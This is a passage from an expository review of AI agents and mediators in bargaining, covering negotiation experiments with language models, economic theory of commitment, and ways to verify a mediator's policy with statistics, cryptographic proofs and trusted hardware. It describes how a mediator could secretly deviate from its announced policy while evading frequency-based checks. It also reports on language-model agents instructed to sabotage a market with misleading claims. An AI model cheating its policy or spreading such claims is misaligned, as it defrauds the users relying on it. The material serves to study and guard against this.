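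Weaker models also accepted contracts that lost money, which would undermine any policy that relies on agents to refuse bad deals. In the lowest of three capability tiers, 19.2% of negotiations ended with a loss for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top one. Erdogan and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 5, which tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of its 180 sales under the least and coarse conditions, but never with full information. In 11 of those 13 cases, the model recommended refusing in its own written explanation. The experiment's software blocked the trades.

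In the marketplace simulation where agents elect a mediator, a trading partner may take the goods and deliver nothing. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* ran it with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents for 200 rounds. Each agent made one of three goods and needed the other two. The researchers gradually added 16 agents programmed to cheat. With the elected mediator, honest agents delegated 57.8% of their trades and earned an average total of 1,556, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk.

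The mediator's design came from *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark in which models defected in every social dilemma unless they had a mechanism such as mediation or binding contracts. Contracts worked less well in the marketplace, where honest agents earned 1,130 with them, slightly less than with talk alone. Agents rejected many of the contracts or let them expire, and the number of trades fell sharply.

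These results come from a single run per condition, so chance could account for some of the differences. When the researchers replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents told to sabotage the market, the first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. The most damaging version lowered them by 13.3%, citing real trades and adding unverifiable claims about the traders' motives. The elected mediator guarantees delivery but sends no information, so it can't protect agents against misleading messages. A mediator that revealed verified facts might help with false claims about goods and prices, but not with claims about motives.

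### Comparisons with people

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then repeated the games with language models and with a program that used Bayes's rule to infer the other players' values. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the maximum surplus and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, while the models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other models usually accepted. The Bayesian program made greedier offers, which other players often refused, yet it earned the most. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones compare.

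People may also change what an AI recommends. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people access to an AI based on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a similar game. One version suggested moves, another commented on the player's plans, and a third could act for the player. Participants most often preferred the version that made suggestions (44%, compared with 19% for the one that acted for them). Only access to the version that acted for them seemed to raise the group's surplus, from about 54% of the maximum to 62%. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for multiple comparisons), and the baseline came from an earlier experiment. The AI's proposals created more surplus than people's own, but people who received them as suggestions often changed or ignored them. If owners have to approve each of their agents' moves, they could also change or ignore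 a mediator's recommendations.

### An untested prediction

No experiment with language models appears to have tested a theoretically optimal signal in mediated bargaining. Erdogan and colleagues tested three simple signal policies (least, coarse and full), but didn't derive them from a model of how agents would respond. The human mediation experiment did use an optimal rule. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* and *Information Bargaining* (all 2025) apply the theory to language models, but with one sender persuading one receiver. In *Information Bargaining*, the play of two out of five models closely matched theoretical predictions.

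A simple first case would be the two-message sale, where the seller goes first. Suppose the seller has a cost of 20 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100. A mediator that sees the value could inform the seller using the kind of policy Bergemann, Brooks and Morris designed, which groups high-value buyers with low-value ones so that the seller is willing to charge the lowest value in each group. Theory predicts the following average gains.

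| What the seller learns | Chance of a deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a deal is possible | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| The buyer's exact value | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| The best signal for the buyer | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The best signal would guarantee agreement, as full disclosure does, and divide the average gains equally. GPT-5.1 would be a good first model to test, since its offers in the two-message game were close to the textbook ones. It would have to understand a random policy and update its beliefs correctly, which the existing conditions don't require. The mediator should also leave some slack, in case the model breaks ties in favour of a higher price.

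## A mediator that cannot bind itself

In the fixed-price sale at the start, the mediator needed commitment to bring about any trade. 30% of the items were good, and a mediator that wanted as many trades as possible recommended all of those and 3/7 of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 items, it would recommend 300 good ones and 300 bad ones, and buyers would buy all 600. Its policy requires it to advise against the other 400, but once the mediator sees one of those items, it would rather recommend it, because only a recommendation leads to a sale.

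If nothing holds the mediator to its policy, it will recommend all 1,000 items. Buyers who foresee this ignore the recommendation and buy nothing, as they did when they had no information. Promising to be more honest doesn't help. The mediator never sends a message that leads to fewer sales than another would, so all the messages it uses must lead to the same chance of a sale. The buyer's estimate of the chance that the item is good must still average 30% across messages, so at least one message leaves the buyer at least 70% sure that the item is bad. The buyer refuses after that message, and therefore after all the others. The mediator loses the most, since its sales fall from 600 to none.

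Economists call free, non-binding messages cheap talk. It can work even when the mediator only wants deals. *Advice by an Informed Intermediary* studies a broker that knows something about the buyer's value and can tell the seller. If the broker earns a fixed fee per deal, the seller can believe what it says, however precise its information is. For example, suppose the broker knows the buyer's value is exactly 0.8, the seller names the price, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the broker reports 0.8, every seller with a lower cost asks for 0.8 and sells, so a deal happens 80% of the time. If it reports 0.5, sellers with costs above 0.5 walk away, and the chance of a deal drops to 50%. If it reports more than 0.8, the price is too high for the buyer. The broker therefore does best by reporting honestly, but the buyer gains nothing because the price equals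 its full value.

### An intermediary that cannot refuse a good trade

A well-meaning mediator can have the same problem. In the earlier case with both values uniform between 0 and 1, the 1/4 rule required the mediator to refuse worthwhile trades whenever the buyer's value, b, exceeded the seller's, s, by less than 1/4. *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (Eilat and Pauzner, 2021) studies what happens if the mediator can't commit to refusing such trades.

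Their intermediary wants to maximise the total gain. It first decides which messages each side can send. The two sides then choose their messages at the same time, or quit. Finally, the intermediary decides whether they trade and at what price, and its decision is binding. Eilat and Pauzner turn this into a standard design problem with one extra condition, which they call credibility. Unless one side has quit, the item must change hands if

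E[b | buyer's message] > E[s | seller's message],

and must stay with the seller if the inequality is reversed. If the two averages are equal, the intermediary can do either.

An intermediary that learned the exact values would approve every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this outcome, the first best, is impossible without outside money, so the two sides would not report honestly. The intermediary therefore has to ask for less information. Suppose it asks each side only whether its value is above or below 0.5. If both say "below", each value averages 0.25, and the intermediary loses nothing on average by refusing the trade. Half of these pairs would have gained from trading, but the intermediary doesn't know which ones. Unlike a designer that can commit, this intermediary can be hurt by more information, because it cannot refuse a trade it knows is worthwhile.

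Eilat and Pauzner prove that the best intermediary always uses a finite number of messages, each covering an interval of values. This intermediary can always do at least as well as the best fixed price, because each side can say whether it accepts that price. For most standard distributions, it does strictly worse than a designer that can commit.

In the uniform case, an intermediary that cannot commit does no better than a fixed price of 1/2. The expected gain is 1/8, compared with 9/64 under the 1/4 rule, so the lack of commitment loses 11% of the achievable gain. Finer questions don't help. If the intermediary asked which third of the range each value was in, it would approve a trade whenever the buyer's third was higher. The gain would rise to 4/27, but keeping the reports honest would require 1/27 more money than the trades could provide.

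An outside subsidy could cover that cost. Eilat and Pauzner compare the intermediary with a fully committed mechanism that receives the same subsidy.

| Average subsidy | Gain with the intermediary | Gain with full commitment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 89% |
| 1/27 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 96% |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |

The first 1/27 of subsidy raises the intermediary's gain by 62% of the amount spent, but the committed mechanism's gain by only 36%. If raising the money is costly, subsidising an intermediary can therefore be worthwhile when subsidising a committed mechanism would not be.

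The uniform case is unusually bad. In another example, the buyer's value tends to be near 0.4 or 1 and the seller's near 0 or 0.6. The intermediary asks each side whether its value is in the upper or lower half of its range. It approves a trade for three of the four combinations of answers, at a price of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the combination. In the fourth, where the buyer's value is in the lower half and the seller's is in the upper half, the seller's value is higher on average, so the intermediary prefers to refuse. The expected gain is about 0.42, compared with 0.32 for the best fixed price.

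Eilat and Pauzner allow only one round of messages, and more rounds might achieve more. They also describe a way to recover everything the intermediary loses in the uniform case by being unable to bind itself. A fixed device collects a price from each side, applies the 1/4 rule, and reports to the intermediary only "trade", with a price, or "no trade". When the report is "no trade", the buyer's value is on average about 0.2 lower than the seller's, so the intermediary follows the advice. The device is now what commits to refusing some good trades, and the intermediary never finds out which ones they were.

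Erdogan and colleagues told a mediator to maximise the total gain. If that mediator had to ask self-interested agents for their values, it would be a benevolent intermediary of this kind, and the agents could exploit its reluctance to turn down a good trade.

### An intermediary paid a share of the price

Estate agents and art dealers usually earn a percentage of the price, so they want it to be high, as the seller does. *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studies an intermediary like this that can neither commit to a price in advance nor make anyone accept it, and compares it with a seller who names the price. In both cases, a neutral communication device takes confidential reports from the two sides and privately recommends an action to each player. Yamaguchi uses the device to work out the most that any conversation before or during the bargaining could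 achieve.

Suppose the seller's cost is 20 or 40 with equal probability. The buyer's value is 70 with probability 1/4 and 30 otherwise. Every pair can gain from trade except a seller with cost 40 and a buyer with value 30. A seller with cost 20 can ask for 30 and always gain 10, or ask for 70 and gain 50 a quarter of the time. The second option averages 12.5, so the seller asks for 70. A seller with cost 40 also asks for 70, so buyers with value 30 never buy. The expected surplus is 10, out of a possible 13.75.

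Suppose instead that the intermediary names the price, with commissions that make the buyer pay 10% more than the seller receives. The device does best by recommending the low price, at which the buyer pays 30, whenever the seller reports a cost of 20. If the seller reports 40 and the buyer reports 70, it recommends the high price 60% of the time and the low price otherwise. A seller with a cost of 40 rejects the low price, so some trades that would benefit both sides fail. These failures stop sellers with low costs from claiming high ones.

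The intermediary is willing to offer the low price because it doesn't know when the offer will fail, so here too ignorance makes up for a lack of commitment. When the low price is recommended, it has a 91% chance of acceptance and the high one only 32%, so the low price earns the intermediary more on average despite the smaller commission per sale. A seller with cost 40 knows its own cost, so it could never be persuaded to offer 30.

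| Who names the price | Total surplus | Seller | Buyer | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| An intermediary on commission | 12.25 | 5.41 | 5.00 | 1.84 |
| An unbiased intermediary with no fee | 13.75 | 6.25 | 7.50 | 0 |

The last row assumes a price of 40 when the buyer's value is 70, and 30 when the buyer's value is 30 and the seller's cost is 20. An unbiased intermediary is content with any price both sides will accept, so in this example it can reach the first best without commitment. Yamaguchi finds that bias always does some harm in this setting. He contrasts this with Andrew Kydd's work on international conflict, in which only a biased mediator can reduce the risk of war.

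Yamaguchi's main result is that the biased intermediary raises total surplus if the seller's own pricing is inefficient and the commissions are low enough. In the example, the buyer can pay at most 31% more than the seller receives. Above that limit, the device would have to recommend the low price to high-cost sellers so often that the intermediary would ask for the high price instead, and the surplus would drop back to 10. With other numbers, a costly intermediary can produce less surplus than the seller would alone.

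Yamaguchi sees the result as a reason why people use intermediaries they know to be biased, but the split of the surplus in this example suggests otherwise. The intermediary supposedly shares the seller's interests, yet the seller earns little more than half of what it would make by setting its own price, and the buyer gets most of the benefit. A seller that could choose would not hire this intermediary, so the buyer or the marketplace would have to insist on it.

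### Promises that are easier to keep

Some policies require less than full commitment, because the mediator has less reason to break them or because others can partly check them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, consider policies under which no message, in any state, leaves the sender worse off than if it had told the receiver nothing.

Their example is a credit agency advising a lender. Half of all borrowers will repay. The lender makes a small loan if the chance of repayment is at least 30%, a huge loan if repayment is certain, and no loan otherwise. The agency's payoff is 1 for a small loan and 10 for a huge one. Its best policy is to disclose everything, for an average payoff of 5. But every time it reports a bad borrower, it loses the small loan the lender would have made if the agency had said nothing. If the agency must never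 do worse than it would by saying nothing, it can certify 4/7 of the good borrowers and pool the rest with the bad ones. Exactly 30% of the pool will repay, so the lender still makes small loans to everyone in it. The agency's average payoff is 3.57.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the restriction does not hurt a buyer who chooses what a seller will learn about the buyer's value. The three-message policy in the earlier example with values of 1, 2 and 3 satisfies the restriction because it never led to a higher price than sending no message would have.

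This is a weak kind of credibility, because a mediator that would not gain by staying silent may still gain by lying. The policy in the fixed-price sale also passes the test, since silence leads to no sale and a warning can't do worse than that. But the mediator would still prefer to recommend the bad items.

*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) deals with lying directly. It assumes that outsiders can see how often the sender uses each message but not how it assigns them. For example, universities publish their grade distributions, and rating agencies' overall ratings are public. A policy is credible if the sender can't gain by reassigning messages while keeping their frequencies the same.

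Lin and Liu's two examples use the same probabilities as the fixed-price sale. In one, a dealer passes all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, so 60% pass. The dealer earns 2 from each sale and values an unsold good car at 1 and an unsold bad one at 0. If it fails all the good cars and passes the same number of bad ones in their place, the pass rate is still 60%, but its average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Lin and Liu show that the dealer cannot credibly give buyers any useful information, so no cars sell. In the other example, a school grades students for employers and gets 2 from placing a good student and 1 from placing a bad one. Swapping a good student for a bad one would lower the school's payoff by 1, so the policy it would have chosen with full commitment is credible.

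Credibility depends on whether the sender and the receiver both gain more from a deal when quality is high. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on quality, swapping gains it nothing and every policy is credible. This is true of the mediator in the fixed-price sale, because its payoff depends only on the number of trades. If buyers can see that it recommends only 600 of 1,000 items, it has no incentive to choose either the wrong 600 or the right 600. Even a small payment from the sellers of bad items would put it in the car dealer's position, while having to refund its fee on bad items would put it in the school's.

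A policy can pass either test and fail the other. The dealer's policy passes the first, since a failed car is no worse for the dealer than silence, but it isn't credible in Lin and Liu's sense. Full disclosure by the credit agency is credible in that sense but fails the first test. Zhang and colleagues show that if the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state, its best payoff under either restriction lies between its payoffs with full commitment and with cheap talk.

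### Hiding evidence without faking it

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) drop all of the commitment assumption except that the sender can't fabricate evidence. The sender privately runs some tests and discloses whichever results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run, so it can never be sure it has seen all the results. Even so, the sender can often do as well as it would with full commitment.

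In the fixed-price sale, suppose the mediator can't see an item's quality but has an equal chance of being able to test it once or twice. Every good item passes the test, and a bad item passes 32% of the time. If the mediator gets at least one pass, it shows the buyer one of them. A bad item is more likely to pass at least once if it is tested twice, so across both cases the mediator can show a pass for 3/7 of the bad items, as under the original policy. Taken at face value, a pass means a 57% chance that the item is good. The buyer lowers this to 50% to allow for results it may not have seen, and is just willing to buy. Because of the buyer's suspicion, the mediator chooses a stricter test than it would if it had to publish every result.

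The general result requires that the sender can always run at least one test. It also requires that the receiver can respond reasonably to unexpected evidence in a way the sender likes no better than any outcome of the original policy. Such a response always exists if the sender cares only about what the receiver does, and here it is refusing to buy. Arieli and Stewart give an example with a different kind of sender, where no such response exists and the result fails.

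The first condition allows no exceptions in the fixed-price sale. If there were any chance that the mediator couldn't test an item, it would have no test result to show buyers for some good items. Buyers would have to refuse those items, because otherwise a mediator with bad results could withhold them and still sell. The original policy recommends every good item, so the mediator could no longer match it exactly.

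Arieli and Stewart also apply their result to a buyer facing a seller that sets the price. A buyer that starts out ignorant of its own value and gathers provable evidence about it can, without a mediator, get the best outcome that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found for buyers. But this does not cover an owner who could simply tell its agent what the item is worth to the owner.

### What a mediator adds to plain talk

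A mediator might be able to commit but unable to check what it hears. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, work out how much such a mediator can help an informed sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. They compare this with what the sender can achieve through cheap talk and by committing to a rule based on the true state.

In their example, a platform relays a seller's information to three buyers, two general users and one specialist. The product suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. It costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to the buyers it suits and nothing to the rest, so each buyer buys if the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3. Suppose the chance that it suits specialists is initially 20%. With no further information, only the two general users buy. If that chance rises to between 1/3 and 2/3, all three buy,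 but above 2/3 only the specialist does.

A seller that talks to the buyers directly can't do better than two sales. If the platform can check the product, it should send a vague message whenever the product suits specialists and half the time when it suits general users. The rest of the time, it should announce that the product suits general users. The vague message raises the chance that the product suits the specialist to exactly 1/3, so all three buyers buy, and the seller averages 2.6 sales overall. This policy would fail if the platform had to rely on the seller's word, because a seller whose product suited general users would average 2.5 sales by admitting it and 3 by claiming that it suited specialists.

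Under the best policy without checking, if the seller reports that the product suits specialists, the platform sends the vague message two times in three. The rest of the time it announces the truth, and the seller loses both general users. If the seller reports that the product suits general users, the platform sends the vague message one time in three. Either report now leads to 2.33 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie.

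| How the information reaches buyers | Average sales | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| The platform relays unchecked reports | 2.33 | 1.02 |
| The platform checks the product | 2.60 | 0.93 |

As Corrao and Dai describe the incentive condition, the seller's payoff can vary with what buyers come to believe, but the two must be uncorrelated. Cheap talk is much stricter, requiring the same payoff after every message. Corrao and Dai also prove that when full commitment does better than cheap talk, a mediator relying on unchecked reports cannot match full commitment.

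The mediator improves on cheap talk only if too much optimism can hurt the sender. Here, some optimism about specialists brings in a third buyer, but too much drives away the other two, and the platform uses that loss to keep the seller honest. In the fixed-price sale, more optimism never hurts the seller, so the platform would have no way to punish dishonesty. A mediator that had to ask the seller about quality therefore could not bring about any trade.

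The platform must still be able to commit. If it earned a fee per sale and could choose its messages freely, it would never send the announcement that drives away two buyers. Sellers would then always report that their products suited specialists, and the vague message would mean nothing.

### The case closest to a company's AI mediator

A company that runs an AI mediator for profit is closest to Yamaguchi's intermediary. The company probably earns more when prices are higher, it can change its software whenever it likes, and either side can reject what it proposes. The benevolent intermediary fits less well because its motive is different, as does Corrao and Dai's platform because it can commit, which the company would first have to prove it could do.

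The comparison is weakest where it relies on a neutral device. In Yamaguchi's model, the intermediary sees only a recommended price, never the reports. But a company would normally run both the program that collects the reports and the one that sets the price. In the example with costs of 20 and 40, a company that read the reports would charge 70 to every buyer that reported a value of 70, so no buyer would report that value. Without informative reports, the company would do best to ask everyone for 70, and the surplus would fall from 12.25 to 10, which the seller could have achieved alone. To be useful, the company would have to prevent itself from seeing the reports and convince its users that it had done so.

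Lin and Liu's approach has weaker requirements if the company handles thousands of similar deals for a flat fee. The company could publish how often it sends each recommendation and refund the fee when a recommended item turns out to be bad. Users would still need to be sure that nobody was paying it on the side, and they could learn little from published frequencies if the mediator handled only a few large, dissimilar deals.

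## Proving that a mediator follows its announced policy

A company can publish its mediator's signal policy, but publishing it doesn't show users that the mediator follows it. *Information Bargaining* splits the commitment assumption into three steps: the sender chooses a policy, commits to it in front of the receiver, and then sends messages as promised. To check a real mediator, we have to split the assumption further, because a mediator can cheat in several ways and detecting each one requires different evidence.

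In the 6-or-18 example, the policy that earned the responder the most money was to say "large" whenever the sum was 18 and 58% of the time when it was 6. The proposer offers more after "large", so a mediator that favours the responder has an incentive to say it more often than the policy specifies.

| What the mediator has to prove | How it could cheat |
|---|---|
| It fixed the policy before it saw the sum | It sees that the sum is 6 and only then announces a policy of saying nothing |
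| Its input was true | It records the sum as 18 when it is 6 |
| Its random draw was honest | It draws again whenever the result is "small" |
| It sent the message it drew | It draws "small" and says "large" |
| It told nobody anything else | It says "large" to both sides, then privately tells one of them the sum |

### What counting messages can show

Suppose the mediator says "large" and the sum is 6. The policy allows this 58% of the time, so the mediator can always claim it followed the policy. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes the same problem in official statistics, where a publisher adds random noise to protect people's privacy. A dishonest publisher can blame the noise for any distortion, and revealing the noise to check this would undo the privacy protection. A single message proves a breach only if the policy never allows it for that sum, such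 as "small" when the sum is 18.

Many messages together can reveal more. Suppose the mediator actually says "large" 75% of the time when the sum is 6. As long as nobody notices, this earns the responder about 0.28 more per deal. An observer who learns the sums afterwards can count how often the mediator said "large" in the cases where the sum was 6. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest mediator and wants an 80% chance of catching this one, the number of cases needed is about

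[(1.645 × √(0.58 × 0.42) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.58)]² ≈ 48.

The observer should accuse the mediator if at least 34 of the 48 messages are "large". The sum is 6 in only 70% of deals, so collecting 48 such cases takes about 69 deals. Cutting false accusations to 1% and raising the detection rate to 95% takes 120 cases, or about 171 deals. Smaller breaches are much harder to detect, and distinguishing a rate of 0.58 from 0.60 would take more than 3,700 cases.

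An observer who never learns the sums can only count how often the mediator says "large" overall. An honest mediator says it 71% of the time and a dishonest one 82.5%, so detection takes about 81 deals. But the mediator can avoid detection by this test if it says "large" 75% of the time when the sum is 6 and 60% when it is 18, which keeps the overall rate at 71%. Lin and Liu assume a sender can always make this kind of swap. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows how the same limited form of commitment arises when a receiver monitors message frequencies over time. In one of its examples, the sender averages 3/2, compared with 5/3 under full commitment.

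### Proving things about a hidden policy

Cryptography can check each message separately, so it also works for a mediator that handles only a few deals. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells a story about Goethe trying to find out what his publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer, but the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. The paper shows how to commit to a secret rule without a lawyer.

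In the simplest example, a seller commits to a hidden price. The seller writes the price in binary and sends the buyer one number for each digit. To compute that number, the seller takes one of two publicly known numbers, g for a 0 or h for a 1, and raises it to a secret random power. It then divides the result by a large prime and sends only the remainder.

With a prime of 7, g = 2, h = 4 and a secret power of 1 or 2, a 0 produces either 2 or 4, and so does a 1, so a buyer who sees a 2 learns nothing about the digit. But with numbers this small, the seller could later claim that the 2 stood for either digit, since 2 is both 2¹ and the remainder when 4² is divided by 7. With very large numbers, finding two such explanations would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which Canetti and colleagues assume is too hard for any cheat to solve. Under that assumption, the seller is bound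 to the price it chose.

Next, the buyer states its value. If the price is no higher than that value, the seller reveals the price and the secret powers, and the buyer checks them. If the price is higher, the seller gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that the price exceeds its value without revealing anything else, including by how much. The calculations are light enough to run on a smartwatch.

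The general scheme works for any rule that a computer can run:

1. The designer sends a sealed version of the whole rule, with a proof that it has certain properties. For example, the proof might show that honest reporting is always best and that nobody loses by taking part.
2. The players check the proof and report their private information.
3. The designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the sealed rule and the reports.

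The players never see the rule itself. A designer who cheats still has a tiny chance of passing the checks, but the players can make that chance as small as they like with little extra work. The guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. A powerful quantum computer could probably solve one of them, the discrete logarithm problem, but the general scheme can use other problems instead.

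An earlier version of the paper extended the scheme to random recommendations, where the proofs show only that the draw is honest and that each player does best by obeying. This is very close to a signal policy. In the fixed-price sale, for example, the buyer would only need proof that the mediator recommends at most 3/7 of the bad items, and wouldn't need to see the policy itself.

The 6-or-18 policy could use the method that Canetti and colleagues describe for random payments. The mediator seals the sum and a random number x between 0 and 127. One party then names a number y in the same range. The mediator writes both numbers in binary and flips each digit of x where y has a 1, which gives a number r. For example, if x is 45 and y is 99, r is 78. The mediator must say "large" if the sum is 18 or if r is below 74. The chance that r is below 74 is 74 in 128, or about 58%.

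If either x or y is random, every value of r is equally likely. The mediator can't control r because it seals x before hearing y, and the parties can't work out r because they never see x. When the mediator says "large", it proves that either the sum is 18 or r is below 74, without revealing which. When it says "small", it proves that the sum is 6, which the parties already know from the message, and that r is at least 74.

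This verifies the draw and the message. It is harder to prove that the mediator fixed the policy before seeing the sum. The seal shows that the policy came before the message, but the mediator might already have seen the sum and chosen a policy to suit it. One solution is to seal a single policy for all future deals.

Proving that the input was true is harder still. The mediator can prove that its message follows from the sealed sum, but it would need outside evidence, such as a bank statement digitally signed by the bank, to prove that the sealed sum is the real one. A mediator that relies on reports has an easier task, since each party could seal its own report and the mediator could prove that it used those reports. The parties' honesty would still depend on their incentives. In the published scheme the players report publicly, which would not work in the conflict game, where strong parties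 must stay unsure about their opponents.

The conflict game also shows why detecting a breach may not be enough. If the mediator proposes an equal split to two strong parties when its policy required it to quit, it can't give a valid proof, but both parties are glad to avoid the fight and have no reason to complain. Either someone else would have to check the proofs and punish the mediator, or the mediator would have to be unable to send unauthorised messages.

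Nor can these proofs stop the mediator from privately telling one side what it knows, as Goethe's lawyer did.

### Bargaining inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can help with both problems. This hardware isolates a running program so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read its data or change its code. Through remote attestation, the processor can also sign a statement identifying the program by its hash, a short code that changes if the program does. If the hash matches a published program that can send only "large" or "small", users know that the mediator can't send anything else, and the company running the mediator never sees the sum.

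*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the sale of inventions. Investors won't pay for an idea they haven't seen, but once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. The paper gives the example of John Harrison, whose clock let sailors find their longitude. He showed it to British officials to claim a large prize and waited forty years for the full reward.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 to the inventor alone. If the inventor reveals it, the investor can take it and pay nothing. The inventor therefore keeps it secret, leaving the inventor with 40 and the investor with 0. With an enclave, each owner can send an AI agent to bargain inside:

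1. The inventor gives its agent the full details, and the investor gives its agent a budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, which offers a payment or leaves.
3. If both agents accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same time.
4. If either refuses, the program deletes everything.

In the model, the agents divide the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. The investor learns everything if there is a deal and nothing about the design otherwise.

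Zero-knowledge proofs are less suitable here because the buyer has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the item is an elephant. An agent inside the enclave could have inspected the item and seen that it wasn't a forklift.

Real enclaves aren't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among five cloud companies, so that any three could reconstruct it. They assume that three conspiring companies would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, and that each would then lose $7.5 billion in future business. Cheating doesn't pay if each company's share of the secret's value, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, is less than its expected loss. This is true for secrets worth up to about $1 billion. The inventor of something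 more valuable should reveal only part of it.

But an employee with access to the servers has much less to lose than the company. If three employees, one at each company, each risked losing $1 million, then by the same formula only secrets worth up to $138,000 would be protected. The original limit would also fall, to about $100 million, if each breach were ten times harder to detect.

Agents can also make mistakes. In the model, the investor's agent pays the right amount plus a random error, and the inventor's agent rejects any underpayment. A budget limits overpayments. If inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the inventor's fair share is 60%, the investor starts losing money on average once errors can exceed 0.4 without a budget, or 0.6 with one. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that most of the gains remain, but in their model half of all deals fail however small the errors are,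 because half of the errors are underpayments. If errors never exceeded 0.01, adding 0.01 to every offer would save all the deals.

### Whether agents respond to evidence of security

An enclave is useful only if the agents inside it act on its protection. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) first had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, with negotiations that would stay secret unless the players reached a pact. Bottazzi and Park expected stronger alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspected that the agents couldn't tell whether they were protected.

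To test this, they asked ten models to act for an inventor. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and another model scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). The inventor's agent was told that it was not in an enclave, that it was in one, or that it was in one and should run a check, which either passed or failed. Each model was run five times on each of ten inventions with each of these four kinds of evidence, for a total of 2,000 runs. The table shows average disclosure scores for all ten models and for six of them.

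| | Told there is no enclave | Told there is one | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

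Every model disclosed less after a failed check than when simply told that it was in an enclave. A successful check raised disclosure for seven models and lowered it for three. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably recognise danger but not safety.

It isn't clear that more disclosure was always the right response, though. The result of the check reached the model as ordinary text, which a dishonest host could also have written. The check was in fact simulated, and no run took place in an enclave. Even in a safe place, a cautious agent might want to discuss terms before revealing everything. GPT-4o scored zero in more than half of its runs with a successful check, so its odd results may instead reflect trouble using the tool and then answering the buyer.

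GPT-5.2's behaviour is more worrying because it disclosed over half of the invention when told that it had no protection, and almost half after a failed check. An owner can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having ordinary software verify the attestation before giving the agent any secrets. The agent would still have to share them once inside the attested environment, and these results suggest that some models would not.

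### Agents that can forget

The enclave works for inventions because the investor's agent can lose its memory of the negotiation if there is no deal. The enclave can also give the inventor good reason to believe that no copy remains. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, treat this forgetting as a kind of commitment that people can't make, since a person who has seen a secret can only promise not to use it.

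In the shrinking-interval procedure, the moment a buyer stops the clock reveals the buyer's value. Forgetting could solve this privacy problem. If both agents ran in an enclave that released only the trade and the price and deleted everything else, the seller's owner would never learn when the buyer had stopped.

An agent can also benefit from forgetting its customers. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it the same both times, at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A seller that remembers the first day charges 0.3, then raises the price to 0.6 if the customer bought. Customers expect this, so only those with values of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. The seller earns an average of 0.45 per customer over the two days. A seller that will forget the customer charges 0.5 each day and earns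 0.50.

However, the customer's average gain over the two days falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the total falls from 0.775 to 0.75. Customers in this example are better off when the shop remembers them, because it then has to charge less on the first day, even though privacy advocates might welcome a shop that deletes its records.

Forgetting can also be a bargaining tactic. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer who offers $4,000 for a carpet and a seller who asks for $10,000. As in Fanning's model, both normally hold out for a while to seem inflexible. If the buyer visibly makes itself unable to remember how long it has waited, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives in at once. The buyer gains by becoming harder to influence, but the example assumes that the seller can't do the same.

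### Attacks on the hardware

An attack on an enclave can expose its secrets or make a false attestation look genuine. A false attestation is worse for a mediator, because users would keep trusting a program that had stopped following its policy.

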